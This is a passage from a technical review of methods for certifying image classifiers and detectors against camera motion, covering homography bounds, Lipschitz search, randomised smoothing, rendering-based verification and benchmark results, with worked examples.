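If the camera only rotates about its own centre, $t$ is zero and the formula no longer depends on the plane, so the scene need not be flat. The textbook chapter *Homographies* gives the same two cases, a planar scene or two views that differ only by a rotation. A car's camera rarely turns about its own centre, though. If it sits 1.5 metres ahead of the axis about which the car turns, 5 degrees of yaw also moves it about 13 cm sideways, and the flat-scene assumption matters again.

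For translations, Durand and colleagues simplify the formula by assuming a level camera above flat ground. A pixel $s$ rows below the horizon shows the road at a distance of $fh/s$, where $h$ is the camera's height. With $f = 50$ and $h = 1.5$ metres, the pixel 10 rows down shows the road 7.5 metres ahead. After the car drives 1 metre forward, the same pixel shows road that was 8.5 metres away, which appeared 8.8 rows down in the original picture. Two rows below the horizon, the same movement shifts the content by only 0.05 of a row. Sideways movement shears the picture, and vertical movement stretches it from top to bottom. Unlike the rotation formulas, the formulas for all three movements depend on the camera's height.

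### One pixel under yaw

To build the new picture, the front end needs the inverse of $H$, which gives the original position $(u_0, v_0)$ of the content now at $(u, v)$. For a yaw of $\psi$ and no other movement, it is

$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u - x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u - x_c)\sin\psi}, \qquad v_0 = y_c + f\,\frac{v - y_c}{f\cos\psi - (u - x_c)\sin\psi}$$

The first formula is simpler in terms of angles. If $a$ is the horizontal angle between the viewing axis and the ray through the pixel, so that $\tan a = (u - x_c)/f$, then

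$$u_0 = x_c + f\tan(a + \psi)$$

Turning the camera by $\psi$ just adds $\psi$ to the angle of the ray.

Take a picture 32 pixels wide, with its centre at (16, 16) and $f = 50$, which gives a field of view of about 35 degrees. For the pixel at (24, 22) and a yaw of 2 degrees, the numerator is 9.740 and the denominator is 49.690, so

$$u_0 = 16 + 50 \times \frac{9.740}{49.690} = 25.80, \qquad v_0 = 16 + \frac{50 \times 6}{49.690} = 22.04$$

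The point (25.80, 22.04) falls between pixels, so bilinear interpolation estimates its brightness as a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the closer ones. Column 26 gets 80% of the weight and column 25 gets 20%, while row 22 gets 96% and row 23 gets 4%. If the edge of a white letter runs between these columns, so that column 25 has brightness 0.1 in both rows and column 26 has 0.9, the new pixel's brightness is $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.74$.

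Suppose columns 24 to 29 have the brightnesses 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 in every row nearby. As the camera turns, the pixel goes from black to white to grey:

| Yaw | Column in the original | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 24.00 | 0.10 |
| 1° | 24.90 | 0.10 |
| 2° | 25.80 | 0.74 |
| 3° | 26.71 | 0.90 |
| 4° | 27.63 | 0.65 |
| 5° | 28.55 | 0.50 |

The curve can bend wherever the position crosses into a new column, because interpolation then switches to a different pair of pixels. Between these bends, the curve is almost straight.

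### Fitting lines to the curve

The verifier needs a lower and an upper bound on this curve that are linear in $\psi$. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) first samples the curve and fits lines to the samples. The lower line must stay at or below every sample, and linear programming finds the line that does this with the smallest average gap to the samples. For the six samples in the table, that line is $0.1\psi$, which touches the curve at 1 and 5 degrees.

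A single line above and a single line below can fit poorly when a curve rises and then falls. In the example, the best single upper line is flat at 0.9, the height of the peak. Two upper lines fit more tightly, one rising from 0.1 at 0 degrees to 0.9 at 2.2 degrees and the other falling from 0.9 at 3.3 degrees to 0.5 at 5 degrees. The upper bound at each angle is the lower of the two lines. Using two lines reduces the area between the lower and upper bounds from 3.3 to 2.1 (brightness times degrees). A fixed range from 0.1 to 0.9 has an area of 4.0.

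Finding the best pair of lines jointly is hard, so Batten and colleagues split the parameter range at the sample where a single line fits worst, then fit one line to each part. Each line must still bound the samples in both parts. This keeps the set convex, which the verifier needs, but limits the benefit. Using two lines instead of one does little to tighten the bounds on a curve with many peaks, and even with unlimited pieces the bounds only approach the convex hull of the curve. The double exposures that Mohapatra and colleagues identified as an obstacle for rotations therefore remain in the set.

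### Making the bounds sound

The lower line $0.1\psi$ is correct at all six samples but too high between two of them. The pixel stays at 0.1 until the position reaches column 25, at a yaw of 1.11 degrees, where the line has already risen to 0.111. A set built with this line would leave out a real image, so a proof over the set would not cover that image.

To repair the line, the front end has to find the largest violation, $J(\psi) = \text{line} - \text{curve}$, over the whole range and lower the line by at least that much. Sampling more angles would not prove that the worst one had been found. Lipschitz optimisation supplies the proof by using a limit on how fast $J$ can change. If its slope never exceeds $L$ in size between $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$, then everywhere between them

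$$J(\psi) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\psi_1) + J(\psi_2) + L\,(\psi_2 - \psi_1)\right]$$

In the example, $J$ is 0 at 1 degree and −0.541 at 2 degrees, and $L$ is 0.825 per degree, so the violation between those angles is at most 0.142. Halving the interval lowers this limit to 0.091 between 1 and 1.5 degrees, and to −0.179 between 1.5 and 2 degrees. Since $J$ is 0 at 1 degree, the worst violation can't be in the second half, and the search discards it. The search keeps splitting what remains until the proven limit is within a tolerance of the largest violation found. The benchmark experiments of Durand and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.01, so the repaired line in the example would be about $0.1\psi - 0.021$.

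The value of $L$ comes from the derivative of the homography. By the chain rule, it can be any number at least as large as

$$|w| + \left|\frac{\partial I}{\partial u}\right|\left|\frac{\partial u_0}{\partial \psi}\right| + \left|\frac{\partial I}{\partial v}\right|\left|\frac{\partial v_0}{\partial \psi}\right|$$

with each factor at its maximum over the interval. Here $w$ is the slope of the fitted line and $I$ is the interpolated brightness. Between 1 and 2 degrees, $w$ is 0.1, neighbouring columns differ by at most 0.8 and the position moves by at most 0.906 columns per degree. Neighbouring rows are identical, so $L = 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.906 = 0.825$. The brightness has no derivative exactly where the position crosses into a new column, so the procedure takes the largest slope among all the columns and rows that the path visits.

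For yaw, the derivative of the position is

$$\frac{\partial u_0}{\partial \psi} = \frac{f\left[f^2 + (u - x_c)^2\right]}{\left[f\cos\psi - (u - x_c)\sin\psi\right]^2} = \frac{f}{\cos^2(a + \psi)}$$

It grows as $a + \psi$ moves away from zero in either direction, so its maximum is always at one end of the interval and can be found without a search.

The formula gives no finite $L$ when $a + \psi$ reaches 90 degrees, because the ray then runs parallel to the original image plane and the denominator is zero. For the example pixel, this happens at a yaw of 80.9 degrees. Durand and colleagues found critical angles between 72 and 90 degrees in their experiments, far outside the ranges they verified. A camera backing away over a road has a similar limit at road points directly below its original position.

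The bounds are unsound if $L$ is too small. According to a correction note dated 23 April 2026, Durand and colleagues added a missing $|w|$ term to the code for Batten's method. In the example, the pixel is flat between 0 and 1 degree, so $L$ would be 0 without that term. The search would then give an upper bound of −0.05 on the violation, although the violation is 0 at 1 degree. One of the checks they describe, comparing analytic slopes with finely sampled pixel curves, would not reveal this error because the missing term is the slope of the line.

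The conference supplement lacks the correction, yet it reports the same certified percentages as the corrected version for every benchmark network. Either the correction changed no certification result or nobody reran the experiments. The printed formula for sideways movement still has a smaller error, with the focal length in one denominator where the accompanying matrix has the camera's height. If the code has the same error, $L$ is wrong for that movement too.

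### How much the tighter bounds helped

Batten and colleagues compared single-line bounds with two-piece bounds on 50 handwritten digits per setting, using in-plane changes and a 30-minute limit per query. The verifier, VENUS, turns each query into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These 0-or-1 variables indicate which ReLUs are on.

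On a convolutional network, the second piece raised the share of certified images from 20% to 48% for rotations of 10 degrees, and from 0% to 32% for translations. Average times also fell, because better bounds let the solver finish sooner. On a two-layer network, the share rose only from 26% to 28% for rotations of 5 degrees. Batten and colleagues attribute the small gain to small movements, which keep the pixel curves nearly straight, and to the shallow network, since slack in the input grows from layer to layer.

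Splitting the parameter range also makes the curves straighter. Batten and colleagues split a 30-degree rotation range into ten parts of 3 degrees and certified 92.9% of digits with two-piece bounds and 90.8% with single lines, so the second piece adds only about two percentage points when the parts are this small. DeepG, the 2019 tool that introduced the fit-and-shift procedure, had certified 87.8% with single lines and a less precise verifier. Batten and colleagues still prefer to avoid splitting, because each part needs its own bounds and verifier run.

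By contrast, in *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), of Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, consider splitting a very effective way to gain precision, provided the bounds are fast to compute. They also say that the mixed-integer solver in Batten's method struggles with large networks. Their tool, Super-DeepG, keeps single lines but removes the iterative steps. For example, because the best line always touches at least one sample, the tool can compute the best slope through each sample directly and keep the best result. They report speedups of up to 526 times on a graphics processor. The tool handles only in-plane changes, although they want to use it for runway detection, where perspective matters.

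Durand and colleagues kept the piecewise bounds but computed them faster. They gave both the lower and the upper bound two pieces, halved the range from the start of the search and processed pixels in parallel. Their headline gains in tightness and speed come from different settings. For CIFAR-10 rotations of 20 degrees, the bounds were 7% tighter and took 40% less time to compute. For rotations of 5 degrees, the time per image fell by 89%, from 910 to 99 seconds, but the bounds were hardly tighter. With the number of search steps held fixed, their version was still 53% to 85% faster, so parallel processing accounts for much of the gain.

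All of these comparisons use rotations in the image plane because Batten's original method can't handle perspective, so they don't measure how tight the bounds are for yaw or pitch.

Lipschitz optimisation can also skip the pixel bounds and search the network's output directly. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this with GeoRobust, a tool that treats the network as a black box and looks for the worst combination of geometric changes. The search takes a few seconds on average for a large ImageNet classifier. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) searches several parameters at once by following a single curve through the whole parameter box. Such searches avoid the slack in the pixel bounds, but they need a limit on how fast the whole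 network's output changes. Zhang and colleagues estimate this limit during the search, and if the estimate is too low, the search could miss a failure. The limit for a single pixel under yaw doesn't have to be estimated this way, because it follows from the formula.

### Six camera movements on the benchmark networks

Durand and colleagues verified 100 images from each of three datasets against each of six camera movements separately. Pitch tips the camera up or down, and roll turns it about its viewing axis. The table gives the number of certified images for five of the seven networks, with timeouts in brackets where the per-network results list them.

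| Movement | Digits, 2 layers | Digits, 6 layers | CIFAR-10, base | CIFAR-10, wide | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 48 | 69 | 73 (11) | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 2 | 10 (1) | 5 (47) | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 (3) | 7 (1) | 6 (50) | 0 |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 40 | 21 | 19 (33) | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 62 | 83 | 85 (3) | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 42 | 24 | 33 (28) | 0 |

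Roll and sideways movement have the highest counts. Durand and colleagues attribute this to both being affine, which makes them closer to ordinary pixel noise and to the distortions common in training. For roll, how little it moves the image may be enough to explain the high count. With the example camera, 5 degrees of yaw moves every pixel's content by at least 4.4 columns, while 5 degrees of roll leaves the centre in place and moves the middle of each edge by 1.4 pixels.

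Their explanation also confirms that the benchmark used the ground-plane formulas, since sideways camera movement produces a shear only over a surface like a road. If the camera faced an upright sign, sideways movement would shift the sign across the frame, and forward movement would enlarge it. The results in metres are therefore calculated as if each digit, photograph and traffic sign were painted on the ground, which is the right geometry for road markings but not for signs.

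The angles have no direct physical meaning here either. The handwritten digit images did not come from a camera, so Durand and colleagues chose focal lengths that gave reasonable and similar angles across the datasets. With a longer focal length, the same angle would shift the image more. In a car, a detector usually finds the sign and crops the image around it, which would remove most of the shift from yaw.

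For the two-layer digit network, the certified share falls steadily with the yaw range:

| Yaw range, from 0° to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of this decline is probably real, because large rotations push part of the digit out of the image. The critical angles imply a focal length of at least 1.5 image widths, so a 10-degree rotation shifts the digit in a 28-pixel image by at least 7 pixels. The margin around the digits is only about 4 pixels, so wide digits would be cut off on one side. But each query covered its whole range of angles at once, and the bounds loosen as the range grows. Splitting the range could allow more images to be verified, as it did for Batten and colleagues.

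### What the 0% on traffic signs means

Durand and colleagues say the traffic-sign result reinforces earlier evidence that such networks are not robust even to simple pixel noise. The result covers one small network, for which they record 178 timeouts, apparently out of 600 queries. The per-network results list no timeouts for that network, so one of the two records is incomplete. A timeout leaves a query undecided and does not prove that the network fails.

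The remaining queries presumably ended with a counterexample, but that doesn't prove that the network fails on a real image either. VENUS is complete for the set that the lines enclose, which is larger than the set of real camera images. In Batten's results for small shears on the two-layer network, single lines gave counterexamples for 80% of the digits, while two-piece bounds certified 26%. These add up to 106%, so if both runs used the same 50 images, at least three images had a counterexample in one run and a proof in the other. If the proofs are sound, no shear could have produced those counterexamples. An engineer can test a counterexample by reading off its camera angle, generating the true image at that angle and running the network on it. Durand and colleagues report no such check.

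The tolerance of the Lipschitz search may matter even more. The published procedure moves every bound outward by at least 0.01, about 2.5 grey levels, and each pixel can vary independently within that slack. Even at a yaw of 0, the set contains the original picture with any noise up to this size, as long as pixel values stay between black and white. If such noise can fool a network, the method can't certify that network for even the smallest camera movement. This would explain why the traffic-sign network scored 0% for all six movements, including those that most of the other networks tolerated well. Running the same queries with no movement would show how far the slack accounts for this result.

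### The runway classifier

The same doubt applies to the aviation case study. Durand and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether a runway is visible, to help pilots decide whether to continue an approach. They used images from LARD, a collection of landing approaches, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a runway as visible if it was larger than 25 pixels and as not visible if it was smaller than 1 pixel, and they excluded images in between. On the 656 test images, the network detected 161 of the 187 visible runways and wrongly reported a runway in 36 other images.

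They certified 16% of the images they tested for translations of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree, and conclude that the network has practical vulnerabilities to camera motion. But 10 cm is a tiny movement for an aircraft. With the example focal length of 50 pixels, moving 10 cm sideways shifts a runway 1 km away by 0.005 of a pixel, so no pixel's value can change by more than 0.005, half the tolerance. If the case study used the same tolerance and realistic heights, the 84% of images not certified for translation mostly reflect slack in the bounds. They could also reflect an assumption that the camera was much lower, which would make the effect of a translation larger.

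One degree of rotation is a more serious test because yaw or pitch of that size moves the picture by nearly a full pixel. But the training included random rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of 10% to 20%, and Durand and colleagues report no real rotated image that changed the network's answer. The 1% means that the method rarely produces a certificate for this network, but it doesn't measure how often the network would fail.

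### What fills the edge of the picture

The part of the picture that the domain model has to fill in grows quickly with the angle. In the 32-pixel example, a yaw of 5 degrees leaves nearly 5 columns empty, about 15% of the picture, and a yaw of 10 degrees leaves 29% empty.

Durand and colleagues tested five ways of filling them on CIFAR-10:

| Yaw range | Black | Grey | Repeat the edge pixel | Mirror the picture | Wrap around |
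|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5° | 34% | 33% | 42% | 42% | 35% |
| 0 to 5° | 7% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 7% |

They conclude that filling with copied image content gives better robustness than a stark border. But wrapping, which copies content from the opposite side of the picture, does hardly better than black. A smooth join probably matters more than copying, since wrapping usually leaves a visible seam while repeating or mirroring doesn't. For the traffic signs, using mirroring instead of black didn't change the results, so the black border alone does not explain the 0%.

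With the smaller yaw range, the choice of fill changes the certified share by up to 9 points, and none of the five fills reproduces what the camera would have recorded. A certificate computed with a mirrored edge applies only to images whose edges are filled that way. For a cropped sign, an engineer who has the full camera frame could avoid the problem by taking the missing columns from the surrounding picture.

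The other assumptions concern the lens and the scene. Durand and colleagues take the lens distortion as known and remove it first, so the certificate does not cover calibration errors. They also use the same focal length for both views, which excludes zoom and refocusing. For translations, the target must be flat and unobstructed. This excludes a sign bent by a collision, and also a sign partly hidden by a branch, because the branch moves across the picture faster than the sign. Methods that use a point cloud, a set of measured 3D points in the scene, can represent such differences in depth, and learned encodings can represent 3D changes that have no convenient formula.

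## Camera motion in scenes with depth

When a camera moves sideways, a branch in front of a sign moves farther across the picture than the sign because the branch is closer to the camera. If the camera shifts by $t$, a point at distance $Z$ moves by $ft/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 50 pixels and a shift of 10 cm, a branch 2 metres away moves by 2.5 pixels and a sign 5 metres away moves by 1. A branch point and a sign point that started on the same ray end up 1.5 pixels apart. This separation is called parallax, and no homography can reproduce it because a homography sends each pixel to only one new position.

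The movement also uncovers surfaces that the original picture doesn't show. When the branch moves aside, part of the sign comes into view, and the original picture doesn't record the brightness of that part. The domain model therefore needs a 3D description of the scene in addition to the picture.

### From a point cloud to a picture

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, use a point cloud in which every point has a position $P$ and a colour. For a camera with rotation $R$ and position $t$, they compute each point's depth $D$ and its place $\rho$ in the picture:

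$$D = [0,0,1]\,R^{-1}(P - t), \qquad \begin{pmatrix}\rho\\1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{D}\,K R^{-1}(P - t)$$

They round each point's position in the image down to a whole pixel. When several points land on the same pixel, it takes the colour of the one nearest the camera.

Suppose a point on a dark branch (brightness 0.1) lies 2 metres away and a point on a white sign (brightness 0.9) lies 5 metres away on the same ray, and both start in the middle of column 16. As the camera moves sideways, the branch point leaves the column after 2 cm and the sign point after 5 cm. The pixel's brightness is 0.1 for the first 2 cm, then jumps to 0.9 for the next 3 cm.

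The slope limit $L$ that Durand and colleagues use for homographies fails at such a jump. They interpolate between neighbouring pixels, so brightness in their pictures changes at a finite rate. Here it changes by 0.8 at a single camera position, so no finite $L$ is large enough.

### Smoothing over camera poses

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because it doesn't need the pixel values to change smoothly. Hu and colleagues add noise to the camera's pose (its position and orientation) instead of the pixels. They draw random poses around the original one, render a picture from each, classify the pictures and take the most common class. For movement along or around one axis, the certified radius follows from the formula of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, with $\sigma$ and the radius in metres or degrees. The formula still applies because moving the camera by 5 cm and then adding noise to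 its position gives the same pictures as adding noise around a point 5 cm away. That holds for pictures rendered from a complete point cloud, but not for a warped photograph, which lacks the surfaces hidden from the original camera.

Hu and colleagues rendered 1,000 poses per image and certified at 99% confidence. In their main comparison, the movement range always equals $\sigma$, so certification requires the most likely class to have a probability of about 84% if one other class has all the remaining probability. The certified radius could not exceed about $2.6\sigma$, even if all 1,000 renderings were classified the same way.

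The test scenes come from MetaRoom, a dataset that the same group built in a robot simulator. Each of 20 household objects stands on a small table in an otherwise empty room, and the points in the cloud are 2.5 mm apart. There are 120 test pictures, taken 2.8 metres from the centre. (The stated room size of 3 by 3 metres can't be right unless the camera sees through the walls, because the corners would be only 2.1 metres from the centre.)

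The table shows results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, after training on images with the corresponding movement. All figures are percentages for the smoothed classifier. The fourth column gives the percentage of images that it classified correctly at all 100 sampled movements.

| Movement | Range | Correct without movement | Correct at 100 samples | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and back | ±10 cm | 86.7 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
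| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Up and down | ±5 cm | 94.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.0 | 91.7 | 88.3 |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 94.2 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.7 |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns, apart from the small chance of a false certificate. The gap is one image for forward movement and 11 images for sideways movement, so most of these certificates are close to the best possible. But the movements are small. Moving 10 cm closer makes an object 2.8 metres away look only 4% larger. Each row seems to belong to a separately trained network, since accuracy without smoothing differs between rows. The theorem covers combinations of a translation and a rotation about a fixed axis, but the experiments test one movement at a time.

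Training the same architecture without pictures of the camera movement lowers the certified share from 81.7% to 55.8% for forward movement and from 70.8% to 50.8% for sideways movement.

A robot using the smoothed classifier must classify pictures from many poses before it can give one answer. Hu and colleagues tested this on a robot arm with a camera, using 10 samples per decision, movements of up to 1.25 cm or 2.5 degrees, and 114 test poses. Smoothing increased the number of poses robust to the sampled movements by at most four. They issued no certificates for the real robot.

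### Smoothing over pixels

In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) return to adding noise to the pixels, so the deployed classifier needs only one camera image, to which it adds noise many times. To certify a range of camera poses, they render the scene at evenly spaced poses and show that the images in between are close enough to the rendered ones.

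This step relies on pixel colours changing in jumps as the camera moves. In the example above, the sign point gives column 16 its colour over a 3 cm stretch of camera positions. If neighbouring poses are no further apart than the shortest such stretch for any point and any pixel, no colour can appear and disappear between them. Each pixel in a picture taken between two neighbouring poses must then have the same value as in one of their two pictures.

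Call the neighbouring pictures $a$ and $b$ and the in-between picture $x$. Wherever $a$ and $b$ differ, $x$ matches one of them exactly, so

$$\lVert x-a\rVert^2 + \lVert x-b\rVert^2 = \lVert a-b\rVert^2$$

The nearer neighbour is therefore at most $\lVert a-b\rVert/\sqrt{2}$ away. If this distance is below the ordinary smoothing radius for every pair of neighbours, and every rendered picture gets the same answer, that answer holds for the whole range.

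Suppose two neighbouring grey pictures differ by 0.8 at four pixels. The distance to cover is $1.6/\sqrt{2} = 1.13$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a winning probability of 99%, the radius is 1.16, so the certificate just holds, but it would fail if a fifth pixel changed by the same amount. Closer spacing helps only by reducing the number of pixels that change between neighbours, since each jump stays the same size. If a straight edge crosses many pixels at the same camera position, no spacing can separate those changes.

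The shortest stretch can be very short, for example if a point is visible only briefly between two others. A second version of the method divides the distance that a point travels across the pixel by the point's highest speed in the picture, instead of computing the stretch directly. The result is never longer than the true stretch, so it is safe to use, but it can require more rendered pictures. In a third version, Hu and colleagues replace the full map with a point cloud from a single view, which a depth camera can supply. They have to assume that surfaces outside this view project close to those inside it.

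Their abstract reports about 80% certified accuracy on MetaRoom using 30% of the projected frames, or about 300 frames per image if the comparison used 1,000 poses per image as in the earlier paper. But the introduction describes the figure as 80% "compared to the upper bound of the resolvable baseline", meaning the method that smooths over poses, so it may be a share of that method's result. Where that method certified only 70.8%, the second reading would put certified accuracy at about 57%.

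### The MetaRoom benchmark

Both methods give statistical guarantees, which can allow false certificates. The workshop paper *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that false certificates are unacceptable in safety-critical use, and proposes a deterministic method that extends neural network verification to camera movement.

The MetaRoom benchmark in the annual verification competition requires proofs of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 version, in which networks with four or six layers classify colour images of 32 by 56 pixels into the 20 MetaRoom classes. The camera moves by about 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. These ranges are thousands of times smaller than those Hu and colleagues certified by smoothing. With a focal length of 50 pixels, a sideways shift of 0.00001 metres moves an object 2.8 metres away by about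 0.0002 of a pixel in the image.

The interval hull passed to the verifier is especially loose when objects move in front of a background. Suppose a dark post three pixels wide covers columns 10 to 12 and then, at one camera position, jumps to columns 11 to 13. Columns 10 and 13 are each dark at some camera positions and bright at others. The hull therefore also contains images in which the post is two or four pixels wide, or has edges of any shade of grey, although the post is always three pixels wide in the real images.

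The hull of a larger camera movement would contain this much slack along every edge in the room. That may be why the benchmark uses such small movements, which cause few pixels to change abruptly.

In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT were entered in every benchmark. nnenum's developers chose to include this one, and CORA's developers left it out. A proof on this benchmark covers less camera movement than an ordinary robot's vibration causes. It can't be compared with the percentages from smoothing, which apply to larger networks and much larger movements.

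### Proving bounds through a renderer

A verifier could keep the camera pose as its input if it could propagate bounds through the renderer. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs in space, and for neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which are networks that give the colour and opacity at any point in space. Software can reconstruct both kinds of scene from photographs. An earlier paper of the same title (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) covered Gaussian splats.

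To compute one pixel from splats, the renderer projects every blob into the picture and works out its opacity $a_i$ at that pixel. It then sorts the blobs from front to back and adds up their colours $c_i$, each dimmed by the blobs in front:

$$\text{pixel} = \sum_i a_i c_i \prod_{j<i}(1 - a_j)$$

Ji and colleagues bound most of these steps with CROWN, using expressions that are linear in the camera's pose. Sorting the blobs by depth needs special treatment because a small camera movement can change which blob is in front.

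If two blobs of opacity 0.5 have brightness 0.9 and 0.1, the pixel is $0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.475$ when the bright one is in front and $0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.275$ when the dark one is. If the range of poses allows either order, a verifier that bounds the front and back places separately would include cases where the same blob is in both places. Its range would run from 0.075, with the dark blob in both, to 0.675, with the bright blob in both.

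Ji and colleagues replace the sorting with a yes-or-no variable for each pair of blobs that records whether one is in front of the other. Each blob now appears once in the sum, and only the amount of dimming is uncertain. In the example, the range shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.5, even if both dimming variables vary independently. The rewritten formula gives exactly the same pixel as the original on fixed inputs.

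Projecting a blob also requires inverting a matrix. The textbook formula divides by a determinant, which gives loose bounds when the determinant is uncertain. Ji and colleagues instead use a Taylor series around a fixed matrix, with a proven limit on the error. In their small example, this reduces the width of the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, while the spread found by sampling is 0.66.

They report that the method handles scenes with up to a million splats and that its image bounds exceed sampled results by at most 3%. They fed these bounds to networks for classification, object detection and pose estimation. In one example, a camera circles an aircraft through 360 degrees, and the method identifies at which of these angles the classifier is provably right.

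The work that Ji and colleagues consider closest to theirs handles scenes built from triangles. It covers only camera translations and gives each pixel an independent range, so it has the same weakness as the MetaRoom benchmark.

### What the map has to contain

All of these certificates apply to pictures rendered from a map, so an object missing from the map is missing from every picture they cover. A complete map is plausible for a simulated room with one table, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a dense point cloud of the whole environment can be hard to obtain.

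The points must also be close enough together. Points a distance $s$ apart on a surface seen face-on leave gaps between pixels when the surface is closer than about $fs$, and the background shows through. With MetaRoom's spacing of 2.5 mm and a focal length of 50 pixels, this happens only within 12.5 cm of the camera. With a road camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels and a map whose points are 5 cm apart, every surface closer than 50 metres would have gaps. Splats have soft edges that can fill such gaps, but they are a fitted approximation of the surface.

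A single map also assumes that the scene and lighting stay fixed while the camera moves. The points and splats in these papers have the same colour from every direction, so they can't reproduce how glare on a wet road changes with the viewpoint. A NeRF's colours do depend on the viewing direction. Ji and colleagues can also let parts of the scene vary, but someone has to specify which parts and by how much.

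A certificate also needs a range of camera poses. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) cites recent work by Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff that computes guaranteed bounds on a camera's pose from the images it captures. Such bounds could supply the range.

### When the car ahead moves

The results of Hu and colleagues and the MetaRoom benchmark are all indoor. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies object detection on simulated roads. It uses Town01, a map in the driving simulator CARLA, and 62 scenarios for each kind of movement. The camera stays still while the car ahead either turns by up to 30 degrees or stands at any distance from 10 to 15 metres.

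They test three detectors that combine camera images with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures 3D points, and two that use only one of these sensors. Each detector must report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the volume its 3D box shares with the true box must be at least half of the two boxes' combined volume.

A detector returns numbers, so a majority vote doesn't work. Huang and colleagues add noise to the picture and the laser points and take the median of each output. They do this on a grid of positions 0.1 degrees or 1 cm apart, with 1,000 noisy copies at each. To cover the positions in between, they use a lower percentile than the median:

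$$q = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{M_x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{M_p^2}{\sigma_p^2}}\right)$$

Here $M_x$ is the largest distance from an in-between picture to the nearest picture on the grid, $M_p$ is the same for laser scans, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$ are the noise levels. If $M_x/\sigma_x$ is 0.6 and $M_p/\sigma_p$ is 0.8, the square root is 1 and $q$ is 16%. The certified confidence is then the lowest of the 16th percentiles on the grid.

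To bound $M_x$ and $M_p$, Huang and colleagues assume that the change within each small step is never larger than the change between its ends. They checked this assumption experimentally but did not prove it. The 95% confidence of the certificates therefore holds only if the assumption is true.

Each cell gives the percentage of scenarios certified for detection and for overlap.

| Detector | Sensors | Turn up to 20° | Turn up to 30° | Distance 10 to 15 m |
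|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 27 / 0 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50 / 69 | 50 / 53 | 61 / 48 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100 / 0 | 99.7 / 0 | 85 / 0 |

In their introduction, Huang and colleagues combine results from different detectors when they say that for turns of up to 30 degrees they can certify detection in all scenarios and overlap in 53% of them. FocalsConv reaches 100% for detection but has no certified overlap, while CLOCs reaches 53% for overlap but only 50% for detection. No detector in the table meets both requirements in more than half of the scenarios at that range.

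They also conclude that combining sensors makes detectors more robust, but the table only partly supports this. The camera-only detector has more certified detections than CLOCs for both turning ranges, and the LiDAR-only detector has more certified overlaps for turns of up to 20 degrees.

Many of the zeros for overlap come from loose bounds. The smoothed MVX-Net kept enough overlap at every sampled angle in all 62 scenarios, but the method certified none of them. It bounds each coordinate, size and angle of the box separately and then uses their worst combination, which discards the dependence among them, as an interval hull of pixels does. For FocalsConv, the failures at larger angles are real, because the overlap was already too small at sampled angles in every scenario.

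At least one entry must be wrong. The certified share for MVX-Net is listed as 99.7%, but the same smoothed detector passed at all sampled angles in only 93.5% of scenarios, and the certified share can't exceed that. A share of 99.7% is also impossible with 62 scenarios.

### Searching for failures in real traffic

*A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests ten detectors on real road images from the nuScenes dataset. Each detector combines the views of several cameras to place surrounding objects on a map seen from above. The framework searches for the geometric change, colour shift or motion blur that most degrades detection, with separate settings for each camera.

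Average precision, the usual score, is poorly suited to such a search because it changes only when a detected box gains or loses its match with a real object. Wang and colleagues instead maximise the distance between each real object and the nearest detected box of the same class, up to a fixed limit. Their algorithm tests the centre of the parameter range, divides the range into thirds and keeps dividing the parts that look most promising, based partly on how steeply that distance changed between points already tested.

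Like the slopes that Zhang and colleagues estimate, these can be too low, so the search can't prove that no worse setting exists.

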